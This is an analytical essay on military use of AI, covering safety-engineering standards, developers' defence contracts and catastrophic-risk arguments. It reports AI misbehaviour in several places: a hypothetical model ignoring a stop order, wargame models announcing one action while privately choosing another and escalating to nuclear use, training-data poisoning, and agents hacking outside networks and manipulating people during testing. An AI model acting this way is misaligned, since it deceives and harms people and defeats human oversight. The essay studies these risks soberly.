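Critics who make this argument go too far when they dismiss alignment as speculation. If a model connected to a military network ignores an instruction to stop, that is a hazard in the usual engineering sense, and anyone assessing the system would need to examine it along with ordinary mistakes.

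In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Regulators often base their approval on it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term differently, referring to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West reply that this is backwards. They argue that the target should come first, from a decision about how much risk society will tolerate, and that the safety case should then show whether the system meets it. A developer that uses its own safety case to set the target is in effect choosing the standard by which it judges its own system.

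Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise "affirmative cases", in which a developer argues that its models will not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. These claims set no numerical limit and do not define "catastrophe", so it is hard to say what evidence would refute them. Some AI researchers worry that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because an author trying to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that engineers already deal with this by writing "defeaters", explicit counterclaims that the argument must overcome.

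The term "red-teaming" comes from security, where a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI it now means trying to get harmful outputs from a model so that the developer can improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think the closest equivalent in military testing is stress testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual or extreme inputs to find unanticipated failures. The difference matters because a team could spend a month trying to extract a recipe for nerve gas and learn nothing about how well the model identifies a convoy in a grainy picture. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the safeguards that red-teaming produces.

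Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the vocabulary of AI safety can mislead the officials responsible for managing risk, but they give no example of an official who approved a weapon because of it. They have better evidence that the weaker tests reached the Pentagon. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating foundation models in defence, chose to evaluate general capabilities instead of building on established military methods. It ended with the creation of an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This supports the charge that AI safety methods weaken military standards, but the Pentagon shares the responsibility because it already had MIL-STD-882 and could have used it without a developer's permission.

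### Why a benchmark score cannot show that a system is acceptable

Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a model's results on puzzles and other general tasks are similarly uninformative about whether it can acquire targets or support command decisions.

A hypothetical example shows what is missing. Suppose decision-support software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 1% of them are wrong, and human reviewers catch 95% of the errors.

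- Wrong recommendations: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day
- Errors that reviewers miss: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a day
- Missed errors in a year: 0.5 × 365 = 182.5

So software that is right 99% of the time, checked by people who catch 19 errors out of 20, still produces about 183 uncaught errors a year. The army can probably accept that if each error sends a drone to photograph an empty field, but it can't if each one sends a missile into a block of flats.

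A benchmark would provide, at best, the 99% figure. That figure might not hold in a war, where the images would be worse than those in the test and the enemy would be trying to deceive the software. The benchmark also does not measure how many recommendations the software makes or how well they are reviewed. If reviewers were so rushed that they caught only half of the errors, 1,825 a year would get through with no change in the model's score.

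The army needs a limit on errors to judge whether its review is good enough. Suppose a legislature decided to allow one uncaught error a year. The software makes 3,650 errors a year, so the review would have to reduce them by a factor of 3,650, which is SIL 3. Reviewers who catch 95% of the errors leave about 183 a year, a reduction by a factor of 20, which is only SIL 1. The army would then know that it had to make fewer recommendations, improve the software or add another safeguard.

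The calculation also assumes a single program. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that errors accumulate when one system's output becomes another's input. If a model mistranslates a phone call, a second program may then list the speaker as a suspect, and a reviewer who sees only the second program's output is unlikely to catch the mistake.

### The earlier warning about personal data

Khlaaf and Myers West had already made part of this case in *Mind the Gap* (2024), written with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. They complained that policy on dangerous AI had focused on whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

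Khlaaf and colleagues gave the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model exceeded the threshold at the time, so developers did not have to report on models already in military use. Khlaaf and colleagues also doubted that the amount of computing was a good measure of danger, since researchers had matched large models using much less computing.

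Their alternative was to look at training data. Developers train commercial models on text and images that include personal information, which they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. Facts about where people live and whom they know are useful for selling advertisements, but also for finding someone. An army can adapt the model for its own use, and so can an adversary with ordinary commercial access. Attackers can sometimes recover training data by studying a model's answers, so keeping its weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret does not fully protect the people in the data. Even attempts to make a model "unlearn" someone's data can help an attacker reconstruct it.

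Building military systems on commercial models also puts the armed forces at risk. An attacker may plant malicious material on the web that ends up in a commercial model's training data, and from there in a military system. Workers who label data or rate a model's answers could also corrupt the model. Military systems normally require traceability, a record of every component and its origin, but nobody can provide that record for a model trained on much of the internet. In 2023 the US Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

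Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that governments might need to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models. They acknowledged that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could still leak its data.

Their prediction that commercial models would enter this work has held up well. At the time, their evidence included proposals, such as a pitch to use OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions, and Israeli targeting systems such as Lavender, which were not foundation models. A year later, all four developers agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon.

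The evidence about personal data is weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues mention a demonstration in which someone combined smart glasses, a facial recognition service and a language model to identify strangers. The facial recognition service found web pages about the person, and the model extracted the name from those pages, so removing personal data from the model's training would not have prevented the identification. The example better supports restricting face search or the sale of personal data than it supports their main concern, the use of personal data in training.

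### Specified uses, new safety cases and human error

A defender of the developers' methods could reply that the traditional approach does not fit the technology. Engineers certify a reactor to do one thing, but a general-purpose model has no single specified use. Nobody can write a hazard analysis for everything it might do, so testing its general capabilities is a reasonable place to start.

Khlaaf and Myers West would agree about the model but not about the conclusion. They want engineers to assess the system in which an army uses the model, and an army can specify that system. Task Force Lima looked at more than 180 possible uses, according to a DefenseScoop headline that they cite. Assessing them all would be a lot of work, but most presumably did not involve killing anyone, and the Pentagon could start with those that did. General tests would still help engineers learn which failures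 to look for. Khlaaf and four co-authors published a hazard analysis framework for code-writing language models in 2022, so she evidently thinks her discipline's methods can be applied to a model despite its breadth.

Developers can also point out that they have begun to do what safety engineers ask. Google DeepMind's framework refers to safety cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is working on them. This reply has some force, because nuclear regulators also worked for years with unquantified claims before they had better methods. But those regulators were judging a particular plant on a particular site. A safety case arguing that a model won't sabotage its developer may be valuable but still not help someone who needs to know how often the model misreads a drone image. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that engineers can use the same form of argument for other purposes,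 but they would call the result an assurance case and keep "safety case" for systems that meet the established standard.

The hardest reply to answer is that human analysts also misread images, especially when they are tired or frightened. If software makes fewer mistakes than they do, a limit that keeps it out of use could lead to more deaths.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold. They argue that safety concerns the harm a system does while serving its purpose, whether or not a person used to do the same job, and that AI fails in unpredictable ways that are unlike human failures. They point to research on self-driving cars, where misleading comparisons with human drivers have helped to excuse unreliable software. Their point about different failures is strong, because two analysts will often make different mistakes, so one can catch the other's. A model may repeat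 the same mistake in every city where an army uses it, which an average error rate would not show.

The comparison between software and human analysts is still relevant, because a commander who has to identify a target tonight will use one or the other and needs to know which is more likely to kill the wrong people. The nuclear regulators whom Khlaaf and Myers West hold up as a model made similar comparisons. In its 1982 draft goals, the NRC said that the risks of nuclear power should be comparable to or lower than those of competing ways to generate electricity. The draft also limited the extra risk to any individual, so being safer than coal was not enough. A military standard could likewise require software to do better than the people it assists and to stay under a fixed limit on risk.

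Nobody has agreed on that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West do not propose a figure, and they concede that such agreements can take years or decades. Starr's figure would be hard to transfer because weapons, unlike power stations, are meant to kill, and the law of war permits some civilian deaths. The AI Now Institute argues that the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous testing can provide enough assurance. A moratorium would keep unfit systems off the battlefield, but it would also exclude any system that made fewer fatal mistakes than the analysts.

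## The developers' case for working with armed forces

A moratorium on military AI would restrain only the governments that observed it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not expect authoritarian governments to do so. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that otherwise argues for slowing AI down, that deciding not to build the technology may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". OpenAI and Google also say that democracies should lead in AI.

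The developers also argue that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, that a careful supplier is better than a careless one, and that much of the work is analysis or logistics and may save civilian lives. These arguments depend on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

### Why democracies should lead

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines an AI system equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A state that had such a system to itself could design better drones than its rivals, break into their computers and out-plan them. It could also do without the soldiers and officials who limit today's dictatorships by sometimes refusing inhumane orders. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leading country might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. Amodei concludes that no authoritarian country should reach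 that point first.

Amodei considered the objection that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror, but he was not confident that they would, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. In a June 2026 essay, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and produce enough AI-powered drones and cyberdefences for every member.

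This case assumes that a lead in AI would be decisive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and why factories, energy and logistics would stop mattering. A country with the second-best model and ten times as many drone factories might do much better than the swordsmen. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missiles.

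Even if Amodei is right about the lead, it does not follow that Anthropic should sell to the Pentagon. He thinks withholding chips from China may be the most important action available, and a Pentagon contract has no effect on chip exports. The contract helps only if armed forces need practice with AI before the decisive systems arrive. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic made roughly this case at the Aspen Security Forum in 2025, saying that the use of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in war was "still under conceptualized" and that developers should work on it with the Pentagon. This is a reasonable argument for experiments, but it doesn't show that the models already in service make anyone safer.

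The argument also assumes that a democracy with these tools will remain democratic. Amodei worries that it might not, and compares such democracies to an immune system, which can turn on the body it protects. His rule is to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". OpenAI is more flexible about its customers. Its national security principles, published in July 2026, acknowledged that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and said that strategic alignment could count in their favour, though it should not settle the matter. A sale to such an ally would need a justification other than the defence of democracy.

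Google made the same argument when it dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. Its accompanying blog post, *Responsible AI*, cites a "global competition" for AI leadership and calls for AI that "supports national security". According to Computer Weekly, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote the post. It never mentions weapons, so it does not explain why competition with other countries had made the old ban wrong. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said in The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that removing the ban might change the kind of work Google took on.

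### Elected governments and the limits a supplier may set

OpenAI bases its principles on the view that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors" such as itself, should decide how governments use AI. Amodei largely agrees. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government then moved to exclude the company.

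The Pentagon thinks AI suppliers should not restrict military use beyond what the law does. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, rejected any company policy "above and beyond what Congress has passed", and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports that he considered such limits undemocratic. The Pentagon had already made this general policy in its AI strategy of January 2026, which requires "any lawful use" language in its contracts for AI services, according to Defense One (2026).

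There is a good case for this view. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. A commander who plans an operation around a model also needs to know that it will keep working, and would struggle to plan around several suppliers with different rules. Michael does accept some safeguards, and told DefenseScoop that he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications". SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. In principle, matching autonomy to risk is closer to safety engineering than applying one company rule to every weapon, although the Pentagon would be setting the standard for its own systems.

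However, a company that declines a sale is not making law, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Amodei called the Pentagon's choice of contractors its "prerogative". The two sides also disagree less about command than their language suggests. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that no company would dictate how the Pentagon made "operational decisions". A week later Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic had never wanted a role in those decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. A supplier that refuses from the start to provide autonomous weapons does not take over a commander's job, as it would by stopping a particular air strike.

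The bigger problem is that the law may permit too much. Amodei points out that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Analysts working by hand could go through only a limited number of these records, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

OpenAI has similar doubts about oversight. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) says that "paper-era methods" make it nearly impossible to review systems that operate at machine speed. The company promised oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. These measures are sensible, but they weaken the argument that companies can safely leave the matter to democratic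 institutions. Until legislators and auditors can supervise military AI, the Pentagon will in practice make the decision that companies leave to them.

### "If we do not, someone worse will"

The developers rarely state the argument this bluntly, but several of their justifications depend on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they believed a careful company's existence could lower the overall risk from AI. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security work, whereas it had kept control of its own. Google considers whether a project needs bespoke research or relies on "widely-available technology", presumably because a customer could get the latter elsewhere.

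An example shows what the argument assumes. Suppose a careful company's targeting software would lead to 60 wrongful strikes in a war and a careless rival's would lead to 100, counting only strikes that would not happen without the software. If the careful company refuses to sell, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival sells its software instead.

- If that chance is 90%, refusing leads to 90 wrongful strikes on average, so selling prevents 30.
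- If it is 50%, refusing leads to 50, so selling adds 10.

Selling does less harm than refusing only if the chance that a rival would replace the company is above 60%. If the rival is nearly as careful and its software would lead to 65 wrongful strikes, that chance has to be above 92%. So the company has to show both that a rival would probably replace it and that the rival's software would be considerably worse.

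In the United States, a company that refuses military work does seem likely to be replaced. Other companies took over Project Maven after Google left. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day after Amodei published his refusal. By May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But replacement takes time, so a refusal can delay a use even if it can't prevent it. President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military was still using it during the war with Iran.

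There is much less evidence that the replacement would be worse. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Each company regards itself as the careful supplier, but they can't all be more careful than the others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supposes that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Such a company has a strong interest in believing that its participation makes things safer.

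The Pentagon bought from four developers in July 2025 and later from more, which also weakens the argument that a careful company can keep a careless one out by taking the contract itself. With several suppliers, a careful company reduces harm only if it wins particular work that a careless one would otherwise have done. If it doesn't, it only adds another model to those the armed forces can use.

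The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for a democratic lead. If a rival would promptly provide an equally good model, the United States loses nothing when Anthropic refuses, so the need for a lead gives Anthropic no reason to sell. If no rival could, the refusal would prevent the use, and Anthropic could not say that the harm would have happened anyway. A developer can make both arguments only if it expects a replacement that is good enough to cause the harm but worse in some way that matters, such as reliability.

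Taken alone, the argument would excuse almost any sale, because it does not depend on what the customer does with the product. A firm selling spyware to a dictator could make the same argument. If every supplier reasons that its own refusal would be futile, none will refuse, even where refusing together would have worked.

To its credit, Anthropic does not consistently apply the argument that another supplier would step in. It refused two uses that another supplier might have accepted. By Amodei's account, it also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, even though those firms could have turned to other models. He compares selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and does not excuse a chip-maker because another would make the sale. He evidently believes that a company shouldn't supply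 some things even if others would. A developer that accepts this has to defend each military use on its merits, and the likelihood of a replacement can decide only the borderline cases.

### What a supplier can change from inside

Developers also argue that a company loses its influence over safeguards if it refuses to work with the military. OpenAI expects contract negotiations and daily work to teach officials what its models can't do. Under its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud systems, has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Two days after publishing the agreement, it announced additional language against domestic surveillance, which is some evidence that a supplier can improve the terms after signing.

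The argument assumes that the Pentagon values a supplier enough to listen. Anthropic was the first developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, so it should have had as much influence as any other. Yet Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on making autonomous weapons more reliable. The Pentagon also refused to keep the company's two limits. A supplier's influence depends partly on its ability to leave, and a threat to leave is weaker when the supplier is easy to replace. A developer therefore weakens its claim to influence when it argues that someone else would take the contract.

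### Logistics, analysis and civilian lives

When OpenAI (2024) first explained its approach to national security, most of its examples had little to do with combat. It was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cyber defence, and the US Agency for International Development with paperwork. It suggested that its models could also improve logistics, translate documents and help to study civilian harm. In February 2026, Amodei listed more military uses: intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said how much of its work fell into each category.

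Even if most military work is routine, the number of uses is a poor guide to the harm. If an army used a model for 999 supply forms and one list of targets, the list would matter far more. Fortune reported that AI was helping American forces to identify potential targets rapidly in the war with Iran. OpenAI no longer relies on a distinction between office work and targeting. Its principles of July 2026 permit some targeting work, subject to "heightened scrutiny", and do not exclude offensive operations.

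OpenAI now also argues that AI may help people use force more precisely and with fewer errors. Suppose a commander plans to strike a building tonight, and a model picks out a recent report that a clinic has moved into the ground floor. It would be hard to justify withholding that information. This is the best humanitarian argument for military AI, and it extends to the use of AI in targeting.

The claim that the software spares civilians assumes that the army would carry out the same strikes without it. If the software finds targets faster, the army may attack more of them. Suppose that an army makes 100 strikes without the software, 10% of which hit civilians, and 300 strikes with it, 5% of which do. The strikes have become more precise, but the number that hit civilians has risen from 10 to 15. OpenAI acknowledges a related danger, that people reviewing a system's output may defer to it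 or lack the time to assess it. To show that its models spare civilians, OpenAI would need figures for the total harm with and without them, and it has not offered any.

Some security analysts outside the companies accept that democracies need powerful AI but don't think they have to adopt it all at once. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) looks for a middle course. He begins with 18 days in June 2026 when the US government's intervention took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide. An armed force that depended on a model would be badly exposed to a similar shutdown, which is a practical reason to test systems and agree on limits before adopting them.

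The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI's agreement cites, supports this approach by requiring rigorous testing in realistic environments before deployment. Adopting systems with such testing could satisfy much of what Khlaaf and Myers West ask for, provided that someone set a limit on acceptable harm and barred systems that failed. Unlike a moratorium, this policy would also allow software that proved safer than human analysts.

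### Warnings of catastrophe and the arms race

The developers see no contradiction between warning of catastrophe and selling to the military, because they base both on the prediction that AI will become very powerful. If it becomes powerful enough to endanger humanity, it will also be powerful enough to decide wars. Amodei fears, among other catastrophes, a permanent dictatorship run with AI, and he regards arming democracies as a precaution against it. He also includes his own side in his list of those who might misuse AI to take power, with democracies that have advanced AI after the Chinese Communist Party and AI companies further down.

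This position is coherent, but the precaution against one catastrophe may make another more likely. If the United States tries to secure a decisive lead, China has a reason to hurry, which gives the United States a reason to hurry too, and both have less time to find out whether they can control what they are building. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if AI becomes powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant.

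Amodei acknowledges part of the problem, writing that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices more effectively when it is ahead, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In September 2026 he went further and called for developers to slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then seeking whatever agreements with authoritarian governments could be verified.

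Whether the United States can slow AI development and stay ahead of China depends on how large its lead is. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that America could slow down without losing its lead, but would need to secure similar restraint from China. There is some basis for an agreement. In *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (2026), DiMolfetta and Robles quote James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, as saying that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its systems "any more than we do". The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

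But the rest of his strategy makes such an agreement harder to reach. He wants China to cooperate on safety while a coalition of democracies denies it chips, builds AI-powered drones and tries to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. To agree, China's leaders would have to believe that slowing down would not leave them vulnerable to that coalition.

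## The view that present harms and catastrophic risks are one problem

Yoshua Bengio fears losing control of AI as much as Amodei does, but he thinks this fear is a reason to stop working for companies like Anthropic. Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal whose research on deep learning helped make today's models possible. Around the start of October 2026, he, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council about recent AI incidents, and by his account their speeches were very similar. On 8 October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work.

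Bengio doesn't fit the usual division between people who worry about extinction and people who criticise the industry. In an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, he called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one. Several researchers have tried to show why it is false, mostly by arguing that present harms can build up into a catastrophe.

### Leaving, staying and refusing classified work

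Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's belief that it must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. In his view, neither country and none of the companies can yet build such a system safely. If he is right, a democracy that wins the race gains little, because it won't control what it has built. Amodei could answer that a dictatorship might well control its AI, which would also be a disaster. The two men differ mainly over which danger is greater.

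The letter concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that it and similar groups lacked time "and people like you".

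A resignation has the same uncertain effect as a company's refusal to sell. If a less careful person takes the job, the company may become more dangerous, so leaving helps only if it slows the company down or the researcher does more good elsewhere. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for the independent evaluator METR, is an example of a researcher leaving to do more good elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

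Many of his former colleagues prefer to press for change from inside. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. People who stay can therefore still speak openly, but *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the option of slowing down and did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

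Hundreds of Google employees tried a third course in the spring of 2026. They stayed but urged Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work, so that nobody could use it in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways", according to the Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. They pointed out that secrecy might prevent them from ever learning of the harm. Their appeal was less successful than the 2018 protest against Project Maven. That same week, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies that would put their AI on its classified networks.

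The employees were objecting to uses of today's systems. But secrecy should also worry anyone who fears losing control of AI, because outside researchers can't study a model that misbehaves on a classified network.

### How smaller harms could lead to a catastrophe

The argument for treating present harms and catastrophic risks as one problem is that they share causes. A system whose output nobody has time to check, or that gives one institution too much power, can injure someone today and also make a later disaster more likely.

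In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made an early version of this argument a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They borrowed the idea of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it may not threaten humanity directly. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

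Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced several routes to catastrophe that don't require AI to become more capable than people:

- **Information.** Software that recommends posts on social media can spread falsehoods. In a pandemic worse than COVID-19, people who believed them might refuse vaccines or ignore quarantine. Political polarisation can also stop a legislature from acting.
- **Surveillance.** AI makes it easier for a state to watch its citizens. If a repressive regime used it to become permanent, that would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even if nobody died.
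- **Rivalry between states.** An AI arms race can take money and attention from other dangers, tempt developers to neglect safety, and lead to a war in which one side uses nuclear weapons.

In their diagram of these routes, relations between states affected five of the six sources of existential risk, and surveillance affected only one. They tentatively concluded that relations between states deserved more research, but called such comparisons "speculative at best". They were right to be cautious, because the number of arrows in a diagram doesn't show how likely each route is, and a single likely route to permanent tyranny could matter more than five unlikely routes to war.

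To compare the routes, someone would have to estimate how much each step raises the risk of the next. Suppose an AI arms race raises the chance of a great-power war this century from 10% to 12%, and such a war raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The arms race then adds

(0.12 − 0.10) × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.00018,

or about one chance in 5,600. This is 1,800 times Price's upper limit of one in ten million. But these figures are invented, and errors multiply along the chain. If each of the two increases were really a tenth as large, the added risk would be a hundredth as large, about one in 560,000. That is still above Price's limit, so the argument gives a reason to take the arms race seriously even if the estimates are poor. It does not give a reliable way to rank it against other dangers.

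Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described AI as making other catastrophes more likely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an accumulation of AI's social harms could itself become the catastrophe. On this accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects.

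Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-generated propaganda has made people distrust almost everything, and household devices are full of security holes. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't calm them because nobody believes official announcements. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society less weakened by the earlier harms might have repaired the grids and recovered.

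Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but most economies recovered, and her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as a strength of her model because it is realistic, and proposes that monitors look for early warnings and critical thresholds. But she leaves others to set those thresholds. Until someone does, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Bareis and colleagues make the same complaint about predictions of superintelligence.

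### From a targeting mistake to a nuclear crisis

Military decision support is the clearest example of a shared cause. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting over a border, and both use software that proposes targets and responses.

1. One side's model mistakes a line of ambulances for troop carriers. An officer with 40 proposals to review in an hour approves the strike, and the patients die.
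2. The other side's model classifies the strike as deliberate and recommends a stronger response than a human adviser would.
3. The leaders expect another attack within the hour, so they act on the recommendation before anyone finds out that the first strike was a mistake.
4. The first side's model treats the retaliation as proof of hostile intent and recommends going further.

After the first step this is a present harm of the kind ethics researchers describe, and by the fourth it has brought nuclear war closer. Lack of time for review contributed to both, so a rule giving officers enough time to check each proposal would reduce both dangers.

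Researchers have tested part of this chain, the tendency of models to choose strong responses, by having language models play wargames. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two earlier experiments. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

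Payne, who works at King's College London, studied how models behave over a longer crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and did not tell the opponent.

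Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. The proportion in which they went on to use nuclear weapons was lower, though still high:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

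Two of Payne's other results bear on the chain. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, so a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged it fairly safe. It also reached all-out nuclear war twice, though never by deliberate choice. Both times, a simulated accident escalated a very aggressive action it had chosen. A safety engineer would recognise this pattern, in which two failures together cause a disaster that neither would have caused alone.

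The experiment still differs greatly from the work of a real headquarters. The models played leaders, whereas a decision-support system advises people who can reject its proposals. They were competing against other models to win a game, and some of their instructions described the leader they were playing as unpredictable. Payne did not have people play the same scenarios, so his figures can't show that human leaders would have been more restrained. Each deadline also came with its own scenario, so other differences between the scenarios could explain part of GPT-5.2's change. All three models are now out of date. The results are a good reason to test any model that advises commanders under time pressure, but they are not an estimate of the chance that such a model will start a war.

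### Whether the feared failures have begun to appear

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other companies' networks during testing. This made it harder for critics of the developers to call loss of control speculative, as they often had. Benton writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. He considers Anthropic's incident less severe but attributes that partly to luck.

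These were real intrusions on outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test, so they are present harms as well as warnings about more capable systems. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the scientists also asked in October for AI breaches to be made public. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues had wanted the law to require similar disclosure.

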